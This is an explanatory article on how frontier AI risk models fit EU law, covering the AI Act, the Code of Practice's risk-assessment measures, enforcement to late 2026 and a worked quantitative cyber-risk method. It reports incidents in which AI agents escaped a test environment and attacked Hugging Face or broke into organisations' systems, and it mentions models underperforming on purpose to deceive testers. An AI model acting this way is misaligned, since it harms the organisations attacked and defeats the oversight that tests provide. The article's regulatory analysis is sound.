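# Fitting frontier AI risk models into EU risk management law and policy

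## What is a frontier AI risk model, and which EU rules must it fit?

A frontier AI risk model is a structured account of how an advanced AI model could lead to harm, with estimates of how probable and how severe that harm would be. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models at a given time. These models are general-purpose, which means that each can perform a wide range of tasks (writing, programming, operating other software) and that other companies can build it into their own products. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market, to assess and mitigate the large-scale risks of the most capable ones. This is hard to do without some kind of risk model, even if providers don't call it that.

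Other EU laws apply alongside the AI Act. Suppose a company trains a model, runs a chatbot on it, and offers the chatbot inside a search engine with 50 million users in the EU. The company must assess the model's "systemic risks" under the AI Act and the search engine's "systemic risks" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which gives the phrase a different meaning. If the chatbot processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must also carry out an impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If it sells the software for installation, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require a cybersecurity risk assessment once that law's main duties apply. These assessments share much of their evidence, such as what the model can do, how often its safeguards fail, and who uses it, but the company must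 express that evidence in each law's terms.

On 2 December 2026, for example, the EU acted on the same harm under two laws, against different companies. An AI Act ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the European Commission also used the DSA that day to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on their services, including whether the companies had assessed the risks.

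### AI model, risk model, model risk

An AI model is trained software. It consists essentially of a very large set of numbers, which training has adjusted, and the code that runs the model. A risk model is an analysis of what might go wrong with that software. It may be a diagram, a spreadsheet or a few pages of argument with probabilities attached.

Bank supervisors use "model risk" in another sense. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive defines it as the loss a bank may incur from decisions based mainly on its internal models, because of errors in developing, implementing or using them. For example, a bank may hold too little capital because its credit model underestimates defaults. An AI provider's risk model can also be a source of risk, because errors in it could lead the provider to release a dangerous AI model. The analogy is limited because the banking definition covers the bank's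 own losses, whereas many of the losses from a frontier AI model would fall on other people.

The vocabulary inside a risk model is easiest to see in a kitchen. A pan of hot oil is a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm. The harm is the burn or the house fire. Probability is how likely that harm is over some period, and severity is how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cook leaves the pan unattended on one evening in 50, that unattended oil catches fire one time in 100, and that a pan fire spreads beyond the kitchen one time in 10. Then:

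1/50 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/50,000

The cook can expect one serious house fire in 50,000 evenings of frying. The three steps and their estimates are a small risk model, which is more useful than the final figure alone because it shows where a precaution would act. A thermostat lowers the second number, and a lid within reach lowers the third. The model also shows how errors compound. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 27.

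For a frontier AI model, the hazard might be the ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and the harm might be a hospital losing its computer systems for a week. The hazard could lead to this harm if an attacker got past the provider's safeguards and used the model against a vulnerable hospital that was slow to recover. A risk scenario is one such path from capability to harm. It has the same structure as the kitchen fire example, but fire services have decades of records on pan fires, and nobody has comparable records on frontier AI.

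### Risk and systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Product-safety engineers have long used nearly the same wording. The definition does not specify how to combine probability and severity. A provider may multiply them, plot them on a colour-coded grid, or describe them in prose, and providers that use different methods may rank the same risks differently.

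Systemic risk has its own, narrower definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. A recruitment tool that rejects qualified women may do serious harm, but if a far simpler model could do the same harm, the risk is hard to classify as systemic because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

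When the Commission began enforcing these rules, it listed the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, offensive cyber operations, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, sets out in detail how a provider can meet this duty.

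Article 51 determines which models carry the duty. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Running without pause, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 of these operations per second would reach the threshold in just under twelve days. A provider can estimate the figure before training has finished, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it may amend the threshold itself, which critics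 regard as a poor proxy for danger.

Two other branches of EU law use the phrase "systemic risk". The DSA never formally defines it but uses it for risks that stem from the design, operation or use of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. In financial supervision, it means a risk of disruption to the financial system that could have serious consequences for the real economy. Readers therefore need to know which law a "systemic risk assessment" was written for to understand what it covers.

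"High-risk" is a separate category that the AI Act applies only to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and assigns largely by intended use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four risk levels for systems, from minimal risk to prohibited practices. Its examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A hiring tool built on a modest model can therefore be high-risk, while other systems may not be high-risk even if their model has systemic risk.

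### Who enforces what, and from when

Supervision is also divided between models and systems. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it also supervises systems that a provider builds on its own model and systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. For the imaginary company with the search engine, the Commission therefore supervises the model, the chatbot and the DSA assessment, while data protection stays largely with national authorities.

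Providers have had to comply with the Act's duties on models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. The Act as adopted gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The rules for high-risk systems were also due in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also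 introduced the ban on non-consensual sexual imagery.

The duties on model providers were not delayed, so for 16 months the Commission can penalise a provider for assessing its model's systemic risks poorly, while a company that builds a hiring tool on that model has no high-risk obligations yet. A provider that hopes to learn how people use its model from its customers' risk assessments will have to wait for many of those assessments, or ask for the information by contract.

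### Enforcement to December 2026

Within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission used Article 91, which lets it require a provider to hand over documents and explanations. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, then require corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. It covers access to the model, the choice of independent experts and the provider's right to reply to preliminary findings, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

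Published accounts disagree on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, was well placed to know, and he gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first letters, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent them. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the Commission's aims by Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology. The 29th was a Saturday, and she posted that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September.

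One set of requests covered safety and security, including external evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, this second set went to the 30-odd companies, which had published no summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Press reports tend to give that figure for both sets together, so it is a poor guide to how many providers had to answer questions about systemic risk. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission named no recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen identified OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

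OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because of incidents that summer. In July, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) running on OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies a second round of questions on 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the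 providers had changed their risk assessments and safety practices afterwards.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 4 December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected it to do so against both companies that month or in January. The same people said the Commission approached the companies in October, but Virkkunen's account is on the record and more precise. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

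Any such case would depend partly on whether the AI Act's duties apply to incidents that occur before a model's release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the summer's incidents occurred during tests. However, Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts uphold it, risk models will have to cover the period before release.

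### The frameworks in outline

A provider must comply directly with some of the frameworks below. Others, such as the rules for food and industrial plants, matter because they show what EU authorities expect of a risk assessment.

| Framework | What it protects | Who must assess |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
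| AI Act, high-risk rules | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems; for fundamental rights, also certain organisations that use them |
| General Food Law | Human life and health, consumers' interests | The European Food Safety Authority |
| REACH (chemicals) | Human health and the environment | Manufacturers and importers |
| Seveso III Directive (industrial plants) | People and the environment, against major accidents | Plant operators |
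| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumers' health and safety | Manufacturers |
| Capital Requirements Directive and Regulation | Soundness of banks, financial stability | Banks, under review by supervisors |
| Digital Services Act | Fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors | Very large online platforms and search engines |
| GDPR | Rights and freedoms of individuals | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data |
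| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of hardware and software products | Manufacturers |
| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity) | Networks and information systems behind important services | Organisations that provide those services |
| Union Civil Protection Mechanism | People, environment, property, cultural heritage | Member states, with the Commission |

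## What risk modelling do the AI Act and its Code of Practice require?

The AI Act sets out the duty to assess systemic risks in two short passages. Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks.

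Neither passage mentions scenarios, probabilities or risk models, but a provider that only ran evaluations would not know much about risk. If a test shows that a model can break into a practice network, the provider still has to work out how many attackers would use it, which organisations they could reach and how much damage would follow. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so Article 55(1)(b) implies that the provider needs some answer to these questions. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for answering them.

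### What signing the Code does

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that followed such a standard would have a presumption of conformity: the Commission would have to assume that it met the duties the standard covers, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Code gives weaker protection. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by the drafting chairs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". This contradicts a 2025 briefing by the law firm UGGC Avocats, which said that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance".

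Signing the Code still has practical benefits. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty than other providers. Article 101 of the Act also lets the Commission take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

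The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk. In a statement that accompanies the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers.

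Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Act does not specify what would count as such means. They may be more burdensome and time-consuming than following the Code, according to Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Code also informs how the Commission assesses these means, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the research centre GovAI. A provider that rejects the Code will therefore probably have to explain how its own methods compare with it.

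### Risk tiers and scenarios

The Code's procedure starts with a Safety and Security Framework that covers all of a signatory's models. It describes how the signatory manages systemic risk and sets out the risk tiers it will later use to judge each model. The signatory must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

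As an invented example, suppose a provider defines three tiers of cyber-offence capability. A tier 1 model can explain known software flaws, a tier 2 model can exploit them on poorly defended systems, and a tier 3 model can find new flaws and take over a well-defended network. The Framework must outline the safeguards that each tier would need. If the provider's best model is at tier 2, the provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds that tier. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must state its assumptions. Safeguards take time to build, so a provider that expects tier 3 in 2028 but reaches it in early 2027 may have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready.

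The provider then identifies the systemic risks of a particular model. Every signatory must assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes an attack or accident easier to bring about or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
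- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The four risks do not include damage to fundamental rights, which the Commission also expects providers to address. Signatories must instead consider it when they search for other possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and risks to non-human welfare. Signatories keep only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Each provider judges this itself but must describe the process to the AI Office.

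For each remaining risk, the signatory writes risk scenarios. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". For the hospital attack described earlier, a scenario might be that a criminal group encrypts a regional hospital's records, leaving the hospital unable to take emergency patients for a week.

### From scenario to estimate

The provider uses the scenario to decide what evidence it needs. Under Measure 3.1, it gathers information that does not depend on its own model. For the hospital, this could include records of past attacks, interviews with hospital security staff, and a comparison with other models that the group could use instead. The provider then uses this information to design its evaluations under Measure 3.2. These evaluations cover what the model can do and what it tends to do, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

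Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. If the criminal group has months to work and its own software tools, an afternoon of testing with simple prompts would show little about what the group could do with the model. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model too.

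The evaluation results then go into Measure 3.3, "systemic risk modelling", which Samwald and colleagues define as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The signatory must build on its scenarios, take into account the information it has gathered, and use "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The measure names no method, but fault trees and Bayesian networks are among the candidates. For the hospital, the provider might describe a chain in which the group gets past the model's safeguards, the model finds a way into the network, the staff don't notice, and the backups fail.

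Estimating the probability and severity of the harm is a separate step, under Measure 3.4. The Code accepts formats ranging from a verbal score to a probability distribution. Suppose provider A rates the hospital risk as "moderate", while provider B estimates a probability of 1–5% a year and damage of €100 million to €1 billion. Provider B's expected loss is between €1 million a year (1% of €100 million) and €50 million a year (5% of €1 billion). The Code allows both answers, but comparing them doesn't show whose model is safer.

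A provider may have to repeat these steps. For example, if its modelling shows that most of the damage depends on how long hospitals take to restore their records, it should look for better data on recovery times before settling on an estimate.

Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep monitoring the model after release, including inside its own products. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented to the Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories that it chairs, how data on real-world use can support this monitoring and complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In the hospital scenario, a provider might be able to count from its logs how often users try to make the model write intrusion tools, and could then use that count in its risk model instead of a guess.

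The trade outlet Digital Magazin concluded from the same meeting that providers must now observe how people use their models. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported only that usage data "can" help. CADE's wording is closer to the Code, which requires monitoring but lists analysing usage logs as one possible method. A duty to observe use would also be hard to impose on every provider, because those that offer their model's parameters for download cannot see most of what people do with them and have to rely on sources such as public forums and known malware.

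### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory decides whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. It must use its tiers for the four mandatory risks, but otherwise it can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. It must also apply a safety margin, because the model's capabilities may improve, the assessment may be wrong, or users may get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment.

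The signatory must take its estimate of probability and severity into account when making its decision, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give the estimate, and tiers need only refer to capabilities. A provider could therefore model the hospital scenario in detail and then decide almost entirely on whether the model has reached tier 3. Relying on capabilities has some justification, since providers can measure them more reliably than they can predict harm. However, the risk can rise while the tier stays the same, for example if hospitals become easier to attack.

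The Code sets no maximum level of risk and gives no method for combining separate risks into an overall risk level. Each provider chooses its own acceptance criteria and must justify them.

Some providers have also wanted to make their decisions depend on their competitors. A marginal-risk clause in a provider's framework covers cases where the provider considers changing its safety approach because a competitor has released a capable but potentially unsafe model. The argument is that if criminals can already use the competitor's model to attack hospitals, a similar model adds little risk. But attackers who fail to get past one provider's safeguards may succeed with another's. Every provider can also use the argument to justify lower standards by pointing to the others.

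At the July meeting, the AI Office stressed that providers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Digital Magazin reports stricter conditions, including demanding requirements for evidence and procedure. It adds that a provider would have to document which competing model it was using as a reference. CADE's summaries don't mention this, so it may be the outlet's own interpretation. Digital Magazin also says the AI Office has not settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

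The Code gives such clauses little support. Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. The Code does let a provider skip some duties, such as external evaluations, if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". But the provider must have enough insight into how the reference model works and no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. A competitor's secret model would usually fail the first condition, and an unsafe model would fail the second. The Code comes closest to marginal-risk reasoning in its security rules, which exempt a model if a more capable one is already publicly available for download. Thieves would then gain little by stealing the weaker model.

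### What the provider reports

The signatory must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. The report must describe the risk modelling results, the estimates, and the assumptions about how people will use the model. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. In the hospital case, the AI Office could see from this comparison how much of the provider's confidence depends on safeguards that criminals might defeat. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the Office can check some of the evidence itself.

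Measure 7.2, which may be the most useful part, requires providers to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its conclusion depends on the model failing at certain kinds of attack. If users then found a way to make the model succeed, the provider would have to update the report. A serious incident or a material change in the model's use can also require an update. For their most capable models, providers must send the AI Office a new version at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

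The provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

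### Precaution, proportionality and other EU laws

The Code's recitals, introductory passages that guide how to read its commitments, contain three principles that also appear in older EU risk law.

The Code gives the precautionary principle an "important role", particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Under the Code, providers should therefore extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, so a provider should not ignore the hospital scenario merely because no model has yet caused such an attack. The recital does not settle whether a provider should delay a release when the evidence is inconclusive, or how strong the evidence of safety must be. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 gives a partial answer, but the provider sets its size.

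Under the Code's proportionality principle, the depth of an assessment, and especially the detail of its documentation, should match the size of the risk. Providers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and smaller companies may report in less detail. The principle is sensible but somewhat circular, because a provider has to assess a risk before it knows how much assessment the risk needs. The Code partly addresses this by requiring lighter tests at set points in a model's life, whose results can lead to a full assessment. It does not specify how much uncertainty may remain after a lighter test.

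The Code covers its relationship to other Union laws in the least detail. The text describes the Code as part of EU law and complemented by it, protects confidential information, and allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. It does not specify whether an assessment under the Digital Services Act or the GDPR can satisfy any part of the Code, or what happens if two assessments of the same product reach different conclusions. Providers may refer in their Model Report to information they have already sent to the AI Office, but this does not cover a data protection impact assessment that only a national authority has seen.

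### What counts as state of the art?

Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art" risk modelling, and other measures apply the same standard to evaluations and risk estimates. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. A provider cannot determine from these definitions whether, say, a fault tree filled in by six experts is good enough.

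The question matters legally because the standard can change after a model is on the market. For example, a provider may have to update its Model Report if the state of the art in evaluation methods improves materially, and someone has to decide when that has happened.

In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue that providers cannot decide alone what counts as the state of the art. If the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept, their agreement cannot establish it. Eder and colleagues would give the task to a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent experts. Anyone could advance the state of the art if their claims passed a check such as peer review or independent reproduction.

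They propose judging a method on availability, proportionality and verifiability. A way of modelling the hospital scenario that needed ten years of data on AI-assisted attacks would fail on availability, because nobody has such data. One that cost far more than another and gave no better results would fail on proportionality. However, according to The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026), the precautionary principle can justify costlier methods where risks are high or uncertain. A scoring system that only the provider could check would fail on verifiability.

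Verifiability is the hardest of these criteria to apply to risk models. An independent laboratory can check a test score by rerunning the test, but it has no equivalent way to check a forecast of how many hospitals will be attacked over the next five years. According to The Future Society, verifiability means transparent documentation and, where there is empirical testing, reproducible results. A risk model could meet this criterion because its reasoning is open to inspection, even if its final probability is badly wrong.

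The memo recommends that the AI Office monitor gaps, collect evidence from anyone who has it, and announce when a new method becomes the state of the art. It also recommends a register of accepted methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. In disputed cases, the AI Office would consult the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

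An official register would give providers more certainty, but it could discourage them from trying methods that are not on it. The Code tries to avoid this by recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety. It also requires signatories to record why they chose a method, so the AI Office could ask a provider to defend its choice even without a register.

The AI Office would have trouble filling such a register today. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out the field's unresolved questions to show what a "meaningful consensus" would need, but proposes no specific solutions. Published practice is also uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares developers' practices with the Code's measures, found no public safety framework for three of the companies it examined.

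Legal interpretation is another way to clarify the standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) studies Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the text from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. Lawyers could interpret Measure 3.3 in the same way, but they would probably find it harder, because industries have long experience of dividing responsibility for risk and very little of modelling what a frontier AI model might do.

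### Why the results are hard to compare

These questions remain open, and GovAI's report on biological risk finds that providers' evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The baseline is the situation without the model, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the reported uplift. Suppose that 30% of untrained volunteers can plan a laboratory procedure correctly with a model's help, 20% with an internet search, and 5% with a textbook alone. A provider that uses the internet search as its baseline would report an uplift of 10 percentage points, while one that uses the textbook would report 25 points for the same model.

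GovAI attributes the problem to the discretion that the current requirements give providers, so both providers in this example could be complying with the Code. It also found that evaluations have focused on the standard public version of a model and covered other settings less consistently. One such setting is a trusted access programme, in which a provider gives selected users access on special terms. If biologists in such a programme can use the model with fewer restrictions, an evaluation of the public version may underestimate the risk. The AI Office also has little insight into how providers monitor and respond to worrying findings before and after release. One priority among GovAI's nine recommendations is that providers should evaluate the risks of trusted access.

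Comparable results would also be useful outside the EU. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the EU should specify its requirements clearly enough that regulators in one country can interpret results produced by evaluators in another. Providers could then prepare one set of evidence for several governments, which would give them a commercial reason to follow the EU's approach.

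The case for leaving providers some freedom is that nobody yet knows which methods work best, and a compulsory test could lock in a poor one. But the AI Office could standardise reporting without requiring a common test. It could ask every provider to report the same few baselines, describe the participants and state how long they had. Providers could still run any further experiments they chose, and the Office would at least know whether a 15-point difference came from the model or from the textbook.

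## How are AI risk models built, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

The Code does not specify a method for risk modelling, so each provider must choose its own. Two proposals are now detailed enough for providers to follow. One multiplies estimates for each step of a scenario to estimate yearly harm. The other links many probabilities in a network to judge whether a risk has crossed a limit.

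AI risk models draw on methods from nuclear engineering. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what could happen next. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and combine the probabilities.

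*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that this works less well for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this with a systematic search. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and what it could affect, then trace paths from these to harm. They place each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. The method helps assessors find scenarios, but a provider needs more than this to estimate how much harm to expect.

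### From a scenario to a yearly figure

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method developed at the organisation SaferAI. They intend it for all four risks that the Code makes mandatory but have tested it in depth only on cyber offence. They do not claim that it works for harms such as bias or job losses.

The first step is to choose scenarios. For cyber offence, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. They keep a small set of realistic ones, most of which have historical precedent, and include attacks where AI is likely to help. Suppose a provider keeps the scenario in which criminal groups encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom. All the hospital figures in this section are invented.

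The second step is to break the scenario into factors:

yearly harm = number of groups × attacks per group per year × probability of success × harm per success

The probability of success usually needs to be broken down further. For example, a group might get into the network in 20% of attacks, go unnoticed in half of those, encrypt the records in half of the cases that remain, and find that the backups fail in 40% of those. The overall probability of success is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%. If there are two independent ways in, phishing (12%) and a software flaw (9%), the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20%.

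Splitting a risk into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate, but it can make the overall estimate less accurate. An expert who estimates the overall chance of a break-in may allow for routes nobody has written down, whereas a list of steps leaves them out.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Murray and colleagues rely on incident reports, past frequencies and case studies, and ask an expert to review the result. They tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but he was the only reviewer tested. For the hospitals, suppose 200 groups each make 5 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs €4 million. The baseline is then 20 successful attacks and €80 million of harm a year.

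The fourth and fifth steps bring in the AI model. The provider first picks an indicator of the AI model's abilities, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The tasks must be relevant to the attack, and the best AI models must still fail many of them, or the provider could not use the benchmark to tell a stronger AI model from a weaker one. The provider then asks experts what the test results imply for a real attack. For example, if this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group using the model would get into a hospital's network? The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers produce a curve relating test results to each factor, so the provider can estimate the risk from its next AI model without starting again.

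Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and revise them. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also experimented with using a language model to simulate several experts.

Suppose the experts conclude that AI would raise the number of groups to 260, the attacks per group to 6, and the chance of getting into the network from 20% to 25%. The higher chance of getting in would lift the overall success rate from 2% to 2.5%. The groups would then succeed 39 times a year, causing €156 million of harm.

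The sixth step accounts for the experts' uncertainty through Monte Carlo simulation. The provider turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For open-ended quantities, they use a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the number of groups is between 200 and 500 and most likely 260, the mean is 290, which is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above 260 than below it.

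A computer then draws one value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. One draw might be 240 groups, 7 attacks each, a 1.8% success rate and €5 million per success, which comes to about €151 million. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert, so that one person's pessimistic estimates stay together. The results form a distribution, and the provider can use it to find, for example, the range that contains the middle half of the results.

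That distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from one year to the next. For example, if 1% of successful attacks cause a death, expected deaths rise from 0.20 to 0.39 a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one death in a year rises from about 18% to about 32%. Averages also hide rare disasters, such as one attack that disables every hospital in a region. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately.

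### Does AI make the hospitals less safe?

The answer depends heavily on the success rate. The table keeps the baseline fixed and varies the success rate with AI from 1% to 5%.

| | Baseline | With AI, best guess | With AI, low success | With AI, high success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Attacks per group a year | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Success rate | 2% | 2.5% | 1% | 5% |
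| Successful attacks a year | 20 | 39 | 15.6 | 78 |
| Harm a year | €80 million | €156 million | €62 million | €312 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

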